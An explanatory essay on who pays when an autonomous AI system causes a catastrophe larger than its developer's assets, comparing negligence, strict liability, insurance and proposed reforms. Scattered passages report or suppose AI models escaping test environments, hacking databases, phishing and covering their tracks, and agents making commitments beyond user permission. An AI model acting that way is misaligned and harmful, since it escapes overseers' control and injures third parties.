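# Who pays when an autonomous system causes a rare catastrophe

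## Why liability weakens when the damage exceeds what the firm owns

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that acts without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars and AI agents, which take a goal in ordinary language and then plan and act by themselves. When such a system injures people or destroys property, the victims can usually sue the company that built or used it, and a court can order that company to pay. But some of the accidents that lawmakers and researchers now worry about would do more damage than the maker could pay for by selling everything it owns. The victims would then bear the remaining losses unless someone else paid.

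Insurance may not cover the damage that exceeds a firm's assets. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

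Politicians are relying more on liability. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) described a US administration that would rather hold AI companies financially responsible for harm than write new safety rules. She also found few precedents on whether damages should fall on the developer, which trains a model, or the deployer, the person or organisation that uses it. Courts may settle that in time, but the defendant may still be unable to pay if the damages exceed what it owns.

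### Negligence, strict liability and the price of a risk

Accident law works mainly through two rules. Under negligence, a defendant pays only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. To be compensated under negligence, the victims would have to prove that the developer was careless, perhaps by running the test on a machine with an open internet connection. Under strict liability, they would only have to trace the crimes to the developer's model.

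Economists ask whether each rule makes a firm internalise the risks it creates. A firm internalises a risk when it bears the expected cost and so takes it into account in its decisions. The expected cost is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. A 1-in-100 chance of destroying a $1 million building has an expected cost of $10,000, so a firm that would have to pay for the building has reason to spend up to $10,000 on removing the danger. If someone else would pay half, the firm has reason to spend only $5,000. This loss of caution is called moral hazard. It is discussed most often in connection with insurance, but government bailouts and bankruptcy also produce it.

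Liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the firm. Customers can refuse to buy a dangerous product, and Trout reads the economic literature as showing that this pressure partly substitutes for liability. A hospital whose records an escaped model wipes out may never have bought anything from the developer, so it can't apply that pressure by taking its business elsewhere.

Public liability is legal responsibility for harm to outsiders. In American law the term also has a narrower meaning, which comes from nuclear power. The US Code, in govinfo's *§ 2014. Definitions*, applies it to "any legal liability arising out of or resulting from a nuclear incident". It also covers liability from a precautionary evacuation, including what a state reasonably spends on its response. The definition excludes acts of war and workers' compensation claims by employees at the site. Congress needed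 the term for the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the nuclear industry must pay for one accident.

### What the law counts as an AI catastrophe

The closest AI equivalent to nuclear law's "nuclear incident" is a definition of "catastrophic risk" that California and New York share almost word for word. It appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Both laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, legally defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version of New York's law in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Pozza, Scott and White say it takes effect on January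 1, 2027.

The threshold is a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
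- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

Neither statute provides compensation for victims. Both create duties to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A large developer that violates these duties, or makes false statements about its risks, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. State attorneys general bring these cases. New York's legislature expressly declined to create a private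 right to sue over violations.

Both states' laws penalize developers for failing to publish what is required, report on time or follow their own frameworks, and the penalties are not based on the size of the accident. A developer that met all these requirements would owe no penalty under either law, even after a disaster that killed thousands. Both laws leave existing rights to sue intact, so compensation still depends on ordinary liability law, and therefore on what the defendant owns.

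### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the accident is big enough. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects a firm's behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as he would treat a $30,000 one, because he loses everything in both cases. Shavell's corporate example was an electric utility that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only its own hundred million dollars.

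His argument has a compact mathematical form. Write A for the firm's assets and L for the loss that an accident would cause. Let x be the amount the firm spends each year on care, and p(x) the yearly probability of an accident given that spending. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A firm under strict liability that cares only about its average costs, which economists call a risk-neutral firm, will choose x to make this sum as small as possible:

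x + p(x) × min(L, A)

The firm cannot pay out more than it has, so it pays min(L, A), the smaller of the loss and its assets. Society bears the entire loss, so the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L.

When the firm's assets, A, are at least as large as the loss, L, strict liability leads the firm to take the socially best level of care. When A is smaller, the firm takes too little. Society does best if the firm keeps spending on care until one more dollar reduces the expected loss, p(x) × L, by exactly one dollar, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on care. The firm stops when one more dollar reduces its own expected payment, p(x) × A, by one dollar, and it reaches that point sooner because A is smaller than L. Shavell shows that a firm with low enough assets takes no care at all, because even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Above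 that level, the firm's care rises with its assets.

In this model, negligence preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does. A firm that meets the standard of reasonable care avoids liability altogether, whereas under strict liability the same spending only makes a payout less likely. Some firms therefore take full care under negligence even though their assets are smaller than the possible loss, but a firm whose assets are far too small still does not. The result assumes that courts set the standard at the level of care that is best for society.

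### A developer with $50 billion and a $500 billion accident

Suppose a frontier developer owns $50 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that one of its models causes an accident with $500 billion in damage. This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. The developer could spend $100 million a year on a precaution, such as much tighter containment of models during testing, that would halve the chance to 1 in 2,000.

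The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a probability, but the scale of the damage is more realistic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in the worst case, a catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover.

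| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $100 million |
| Expected damage to society | $500 million | $250 million |
| Expected payout by the developer | $50 million | $25 million |
| Total cost to society | $500 million | $350 million |
| Total cost to the developer | $50 million | $125 million |

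The precaution costs $100 million and prevents an average of $250 million in damage a year, so it is worthwhile for society. The developer pays the same $100 million but saves only $25 million in expected payouts, so under plain strict liability it declines. Its expected savings equal its assets multiplied by the cut in probability (1 in 2,000). For those savings to reach $100 million, the developer would need $200 billion in assets, four times what it has.

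The developer values each reduction in risk at a tenth of its worth, because it stands to lose only a tenth of the damage. It would reject the precaution at any price above $25 million, although the precaution is worth $250 million to society. This is true even if no one at the company is reckless, the managers know the odds, the courts work perfectly and the victims win every case.

A second distortion concerns whether to run the risky activity at all. Suppose a model yields some yearly benefit after ordinary costs. With the precaution in place and the accident risk counted, the model is worth using, from society's point of view, only if that benefit exceeds $350 million. The developer will go ahead once the benefit passes $50 million. Shavell treats this separately from carelessness because a rule that fixes one may not fix the other. For example, if a regulator ordered the developer to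 adopt the precaution, the developer would still create an expected loss of $250 million while counting only $25 million of it.

By the same arithmetic, liability can leave a developer with no incentive to invest in measures that limit damage once an accident has begun. An emergency shutdown system that shrank the $500 billion accident to $100 billion without making it any less likely would save society an average of $400 million a year, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

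The amount a real developer has at stake is less certain than the $50 billion used here. In the formula, A is whatever a court judgment can reach. A company's market value on the day before the accident probably overstates this, because buyers would pay less for the business on the day after, and lenders with a claim on specific assets collect ahead of the victims. Managers may also fear for their careers or their consciences, which the formula doesn't include. Trout relays a point from the economist T. Randolph Beard that creditors can't seize money a firm has already spent on safety, which makes safety a little cheaper for a firm that might go under. For the $50 billion developer, this discount is the $100 million outlay times 1 in 2,000, or $50,000 a year, which is too small to make a difference at such low odds.

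### Why the firm will not fix this by buying insurance

A policy covering the full $500 billion, priced at the expected loss, would cost the developer $500 million a year. Nine-tenths of that premium would pay for damage the developer would not have to cover if it were uninsured. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm whose assets are smaller than the possible loss buys no liability insurance, and that a more cautious firm also goes without if its assets are low enough.

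A law could require developers to buy this insurance. If the insurer can see whether a developer has adopted the precaution, it will charge $250 million with the precaution and $500 million without it, so the developer will spend $100 million on the precaution to save $250 million on the premium. But if the insurer cannot see the difference, it must charge every developer the same premium, and the developer then has no reason to take even the limited care it would have taken to protect its own $50 billion. Compulsory insurance can therefore make an accident more likely than having no insurance. Insurers would also have to be willing to sell $500 billion of cover, and Anthropic's warning to investors gives reason to doubt that they would.

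Lawmakers could instead require every developer to own a minimum amount, here $200 billion. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can shut out firms that ought to be operating. His 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would keep out an owner with less than that, even one willing to pay the $100,000.

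### Two jobs and six proposals

Liability is meant to compensate victims and to induce care, and it can do one without the other. In the running example, the victims could recover at most $50 billion, or 10% of their losses. If the treasury promised to pay the missing $450 billion, they would be fully compensated, but the developer would still refuse the precaution because its own payout would not have changed. If the government instead taxed the developer an extra $250 million a year for going without the precaution, the developer would adopt it. If the accident still happened, the victims would be no better off unless someone had set the money aside for them.

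Six arrangements compete for these jobs:

- Courts could go on applying existing law and make the developer pay whatever they find it owes, as far as its assets stretch.
- Strict liability with punitive damages would let courts charge a developer extra after a near miss, an accident with payable damages that could easily have been a catastrophe.
- Capped liability with an industry pool, the American approach to nuclear power, puts a ceiling on the bill for one accident and has the other firms in the industry help to pay it.
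- Government cover, as in space launch, leaves the first layer of losses to private insurance and puts the state behind a further layer above it.
- A risk-based fee would have each developer pay the government in advance, in proportion to the danger its models pose.
- A no-fault fund, as with vaccines, pays the injured without a finding of blame and usually restricts their right to sue in return.

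## Relying on existing liability law

The simplest arrangement is to rely on existing law. People hurt by an AI system sue, and courts decide who pays under the rules that already govern car crashes and bridge collapses. This is the US administration's stated policy.

### The case for leaving it to the courts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Several AI executives and researchers had just warned of catastrophe, and Bessent accused the companies of also wanting protection from lawsuits. He rejected that protection in a television interview that Pringle describes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026), saying, "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves,"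 and that they could slow down whenever they liked.

David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, wants product liability and market pressure to discipline developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability. Sacks doubts that the danger is as large as the warnings suggest, and said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

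*A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, argues that liability law is general-purpose and has adapted to new technologies before. Someone who commits fraud with an AI system is already liable for fraud, and someone who uses one carelessly can already be sued for negligence. Some of the lawyers who sue AI companies are nearly as confident in existing law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several of these cases, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that current consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to rein in AI companies while Washington is gridlocked.

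The strongest argument for relying on existing liability law is that juries and developers have better information than regulators. A regulator has to estimate a model's dangers before anything has gone wrong, while a jury examines a particular failure with help from experts on both sides. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes this point, though it argues for strict liability rather than the law as it stands. The developer also knows the model better than any agency does, and can change its precautions the day it learns something new.

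In Weil's account of their article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw tort law, the body of law under which people sue for injuries, as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms and worried that judges would develop it too slowly. They also thought that an irrational developer might carelessly press ahead however much it stood to lose. Ramakrishnan's later *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence law for AI at length, but still argues that lawsuits alone are inadequate and that regulation before harm occurs is urgent.

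The dispute over whether litigation is slower than regulation goes back at least to a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley, who expected any new agency to fall under the influence of the industry it regulated, asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Marcus revisits the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), where he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, since aviation has both.

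The members of Congress who most favor liability don't treat existing law as sufficient. Stanciuc describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. These bills would be unnecessary if courts would clearly reach the same results under existing law.

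### What American victims would have to prove

Suppose a model under test breaks out of its developer's computers, enters a hospital network and wipes the records. Some patients die because their doctors can no longer see which drugs they take. The first half of this happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pringle reports that Bessent called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management, and Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it.

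The patients' families would probably sue for negligence, which Ramakrishnan calls the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that the law compensates their kind of loss.

Duty is easy to establish for deaths and physical injuries but much harder for purely financial loss, which American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid only in narrow circumstances. A supplier that lost a month's sales because the hospital closed would usually recover nothing. Ramakrishnan describes a "remedial black-hole" in which a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer and neither the developer nor anyone else is liable. He thinks courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do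 things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

In a catastrophe this gap could be enormous. Suppose $300 billion of the $500 billion loss in the running example were trade lost by businesses whose own property was undamaged. Under the ordinary rule the developer would owe at most $200 billion. That is still four times what it owns, so the gap would not change its incentives, but hundreds of thousands of firms might have no claim.

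The parties would mostly dispute breach, the failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula that economists still use: a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test the developer in the example is plainly negligent, because it declined to spend $100 million to prevent an average of $250 million in damage. But someone has to present those numbers, or rough estimates of them, to a jury. No official has to estimate the risk in advance, but the developer does, and a court may have to reconstruct the estimate years later, so the claim that existing law "needs no forecast" is only half true.

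In practice, juries rely on what careful firms in the industry normally do, and frontier AI has few settled norms. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while norms are still forming. He still expects negligence law to push companies toward better controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University sees less difficulty in proving fault. She says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

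Ramakrishnan would turn that intuition into a rule. When a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, the jury could find the developer negligent with no further evidence of carelessness. He thinks victims of egregious behaviour could often find such evidence anyway, but the search costs money, lowers the settlements they can get and may deter some from suing.

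Product liability, the doctrine Sacks invokes, looks more promising for the victims. A maker is strictly liable if a unit has a flaw that was not part of its design. If the design itself is bad, though, many states require proof that a feasible safer design existed, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. Victims can also sue over missing warnings, but that claim would be little use to a patient who never dealt with the AI company.

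Product liability applies only if a court accepts that software is a product. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that American courts have usually classed standalone code as a service, which leaves negligence as the main claim. The best-known ruling the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product and let the claims go forward, including claims against Google, which had supplied computing infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) calls the decision a "game-changer".

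That seems too strong. The judge was deciding whether the case could proceed, and the case never reached a verdict because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits. Ramakrishnan says that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. The settlements also show a weakness in the idea that law adapts case by case, because defendants can pay to end the cases that would have set the precedents.

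Product liability is also hard to apply to the escaped model, because it covers things that a business sells or distributes, and the developer had not sold this one. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, stolen models and many free releases among the situations that product liability would miss. The Hugging Face break-in began with internal use.

The families could also argue that training or running frontier models is an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Courts impose strict liability for such activities. Under the most recent Restatement, an influential summary of American common law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The danger that developers describe might satisfy the first condition. But more than a billion people use AI, so the families' lawyer would have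 to persuade the judge that the relevant activity is narrower, such as testing a frontier model with hacking skills. An older version of the test also considers the activity's value to the community, and Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

Criminal and computer-misuse law offers limited help. Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law."

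### Europe's product rules and the missing companion law

From 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer pays if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The old directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one does not.

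Constantin presents this as Europe reaching the same conclusion as Sacks. The resemblance is partial, because Sacks would rely on liability instead of regulation, while Europe has added liability alongside regulation. The EU's AI Act includes fines, which Axios says regulators have begun to enforce.

The directive leaves some large gaps in liability for a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally, so the families of the dead patients could claim but the hospital could not. A manufacturer is also not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which might well protect a developer whose model broke out during a test. Member states can also exempt a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific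 knowledge of the time, and a developer surprised by its own model would surely raise that defence.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by hospitals and other businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads both texts as an official admission that victims of AI face unusual difficulty with evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Without it, a European business harmed by an AI system must rely on its national law of negligence and contract.

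### What road vehicles have shown so far

Cars are the autonomous systems with the longest record in court. Haykel reports that Uber and Tesla avoided liability in most cases over crashes involving automated driving, until a Florida jury found against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025.

In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, a feature that steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert, drove off the end of a road while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. A jury put compensatory damages at about $129 million and assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

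This case is somewhat encouraging for supporters of existing law. An ordinary jury heard evidence about complicated software, weighed a driver's mistake against a company's design choices, and awarded damages. But the process took more than six years, and Tesla could easily pay the award. The case provides little evidence of what happens when the defendant's entire value would cover only a tenth of the loss. Autopilot was also not fully autonomous, so an inattentive driver could still share the blame.

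Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the car's insurer pays the injured person directly. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from the maker, or from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves.

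This shifts the technical dispute with the car company from the injured pedestrian to the insurer, which is better placed to sue because it has engineers, crash data and hundreds of similar claims. The insurer must still prove the same things, however, so the maker pays only where it is liable under ordinary product liability or negligence law. The scheme also depends on insurance being compulsory and on a single crash rarely costing more than an insurer can pay, and neither condition holds for frontier AI. It could work for an AI delivery robot, but there would be no insurer to pay first after the $500 billion accident.

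### Tracing the harm to a defendant

All of these rules assume that victims can connect their injury to a particular party. With AI, several parties are usually involved between the training of a model and the damage. Hyperdimensional's *where we are headed part ii* describes a hypothetical startup that builds a sales agent on top of a frontier model and sells it to a struggling company. The company's managers instruct the agent to be more aggressive, and in a small fraction of its conversations it makes defamatory claims about competitors. Everyone agrees that the competitors can sue, but it is much less clear whether they should sue the managers, the startup or the model's developer.

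Courts have some precedents for deployers' liability but very few for developers'. Haykel recounts that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for its chatbot's wrong advice to a bereaved passenger about a refund. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a case simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Some senators would make both makers and users civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

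*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a more careful way to divide liability. A court would go through the agent's log and ask whether the harmful step served the user's goal, whether it fell within the permissions the user had granted, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Because the agent chose how to pursue the man's goal, much as an independent contractor would, liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer that let it make such commitments unchecked. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

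The scheme depends heavily on the log, which the defendant normally controls. Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That would help in most commercial disputes, but it might not when a model has copied itself to outside servers, because the developer could have kept perfect logs until the escape and have none for the hours when the damage occurred.

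In a catastrophe this large, however, the split of blame between developer and deployer affects the developer's incentives less than it might seem. Suppose a jury gave the $50 billion developer a third of the blame, as in the Tesla case, and state law made each defendant pay only its own share. A third of $500 billion is about $167 billion, so the developer would still lose everything. Its expected payout would start to fall only if its share dropped below 10%. The split matters more to the victims, because the rest of the blame might fall on a startup with almost no assets.

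#### Criminals, free downloads and foreign firms

When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, courts must decide whether that person's crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. American courts often let victims sue a company for someone else's crime if the foreseeable risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. AI developers would find it difficult to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse. Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A lawyer for the victims of an attack would present that report to the jury as evidence.

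Liability also gives a developer some reason to look less hard for the dangers of its models and to disclose less, because its findings can become evidence for future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan considers this effect especially disturbing, because society depends on these companies to discover the risks. It also weakens the information argument for lawsuits, because although a developer knows more than a regulator, the prospect of a trial may discourage it from learning more.

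A developer that guarded its model badly could be negligent if someone stole the model and used it in an attack. But Weil concedes that companies may be unable to keep out government hackers, however much the companies stand to pay in damages. He would have the government help them directly with security.

Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor how people use the model or take it back, and users can remove the safeguards. Weil thinks that Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its free models. He contrasts this with a longer chain in which Chinese laboratories learn from the free model, OpenAI takes less care as it hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system causes an accident. No court would make Meta pay for that accident, even if the release raised the risk. The EU directive is more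 lenient toward this kind of sharing because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Victims may be unable to get compensation from a foreign developer even when the cause of the harm is known. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Patients who receive bad advice have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. Even if the patients won a case against the developer at home, they might have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. American victims of a Chinese model would have the same problem in China, and Weil doubts that a treaty to enforce such judgments is feasible. The EU directive partly addresses this by letting victims claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe, although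 a small importer could also be unable to pay.

#### Accidents with many systems

Several systems that each behave tolerably well might also cause an accident together. For example, trading agents from ten developers might react to one another's sales and crash an electricity market, leaving hospitals without power. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Each developer could answer, perhaps truthfully, that the other nine agents would have caused the crash even without its own.

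American courts have relaxed this test before. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly toward the same man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover from manufacturers according to market share, because the women couldn't identify which company had made the pills. Neither solution fits an accident involving ten trading agents well, because the agents are different products, unlike the chemically identical pills, and possibly none of their developers was careless, as both hunters were. Under negligence law, the victims of such an accident could lose against every defendant.

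### The example under negligence

If courts worked perfectly, they could trace the $500 billion accident to the developer and would know that a reasonable developer would have spent the $100 million on the precaution. A developer that skipped the precaution would then have to pay everything it had if the accident occurred, while one that took it would owe nothing because it was not negligent.

| Developer with $50 billion, per year | Strict liability | Negligence |
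|---|---|---|
| Expected payout without the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected payout with the precaution | $25 million | $0 |
| Saving from the precaution | $25 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Assets needed for the saving to cover the cost | $200 billion | $100 billion |

Under a negligence rule, the precaution saves the developer $50 million instead of $25 million, because it ends the developer's liability as well as halving the risk. That is only half of what the precaution costs, so the developer still refuses to take it. If the developer had $100 billion in assets, the saving would be $100 billion × 1/1,000, or $100 million, which would just cover the cost.

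The reason that this is half the figure under strict liability is easier to see in symbols. Write c for the cost of the precaution, p₀ for the chance of an accident without it and p₁ for the chance with it. A developer with assets A, too small to cover the loss, takes the precaution if:

- under strict liability, A × (p₀ − p₁) is at least c;
- under negligence, A × p₀ is at least c.

Under strict liability, a precaution lowers the developer's expected liability only by the share of the risk it removes. Here that share is half, so the developer needs twice the assets it would need under negligence to have a financial reason to take the precaution. The gap is smaller for more effective precautions. If the same $100 million cut the risk by 90%, the developer would need about $111 billion under strict liability, slightly more than the $100 billion under negligence. A precaution that cut the risk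 by only a quarter would still be worthwhile for society, since it would prevent $125 million in expected damage, but the developer would need $400 billion under strict liability.

This advantage would shrink in practice because victims could not always prove negligence in court. If they could prove only half the time that the developer had skipped a reasonable precaution, its expected payout for skipping it would halve, and the assets needed would rise to $200 billion, the same as under strict liability. If they succeeded less often than that, as they may given how unsettled the standards are, negligence would give a weaker incentive than strict liability. Difficulty tracing accidents would weaken both rules. If victims could identify the developer in only half of such accidents, the assets needed under each rule would double again.

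The precaution also has to be one that a court would demand. Weil points out that negligence law requires only well-established safety practices, and he says his opponents accept this. If the developer could invent a better form of containment that no other company uses, a jury would be unlikely to call the developer careless for failing to do so, and the developer would save nothing in damages by trying.

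Negligence also gives developers a worse incentive than strict liability when they decide whether to run the model at all. A developer rich enough to take the precaution pays $100 million for it and expects no damages, so it will run any model that earns more than $100 million a year. Society would want the model to earn at least $350 million a year, because an accident remains possible. Under strict liability, a developer with $200 billion would expect to pay another $100 million a year in damages even after taking the precaution, so it would run the model only if it earned at least $200 million a year.

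Victims recover the least when the negligence rule works as intended. If a developer with $200 billion takes the precaution and the accident happens anyway, the developer has not been negligent, and the victims recover nothing from it. The victims of the careless developer with $50 billion would at least divide its assets.

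## Strict liability with punitive damages for near misses

Neither negligence nor plain strict liability gets the $50 billion developer to buy the $100 million precaution, because no court could collect the full $500 billion after the accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts collect the money earlier, by making the developer pay after a near miss for both the harm it did and the catastrophe it risked.

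### Three changes to the law

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish or deter. Weil presented the same package at Harvard two years later, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

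The strict liability would rest on the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should extend this rule to the creation of powerful systems that nobody fully understands. He thinks courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests on a model it should never have released would probably win a negligence case.

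Weil considers this a fairly modest request, because the doctrine already exists. But he told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that judges were unlikely to apply it to software unless someone persuaded them of the danger. Legislators could act instead. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the original developer would be liable if the victims proved that this would be a tort had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

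Strict liability has gained supporters since then. Kahn (2026) linked the growing support to a run of incidents with rogue agents in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, but warned that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source development. Tsalidis (2026) argued for it in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published by the Future of Life Institute, but only for developers of the most powerful systems and only if those systems cause a catastrophe. In that case, the developer in the running example avoids paying nine-tenths of the damages. Weil made this criticism of Anthropic in 2024, when the company told California lawmakers that it preferred liability for actual catastrophes to enforcement before any harm.

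Other scholars oppose a broad strict liability rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls across-the-board strict liability for AI "a siren song". Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it would increase duplicate insurance cover, leaving the people it protects worse off if the duplication cost them more than the added safety was worth. His argument seems strongest for ordinary injuries, which people can already insure against, and weaker against charging developers for losses that nobody can insure.

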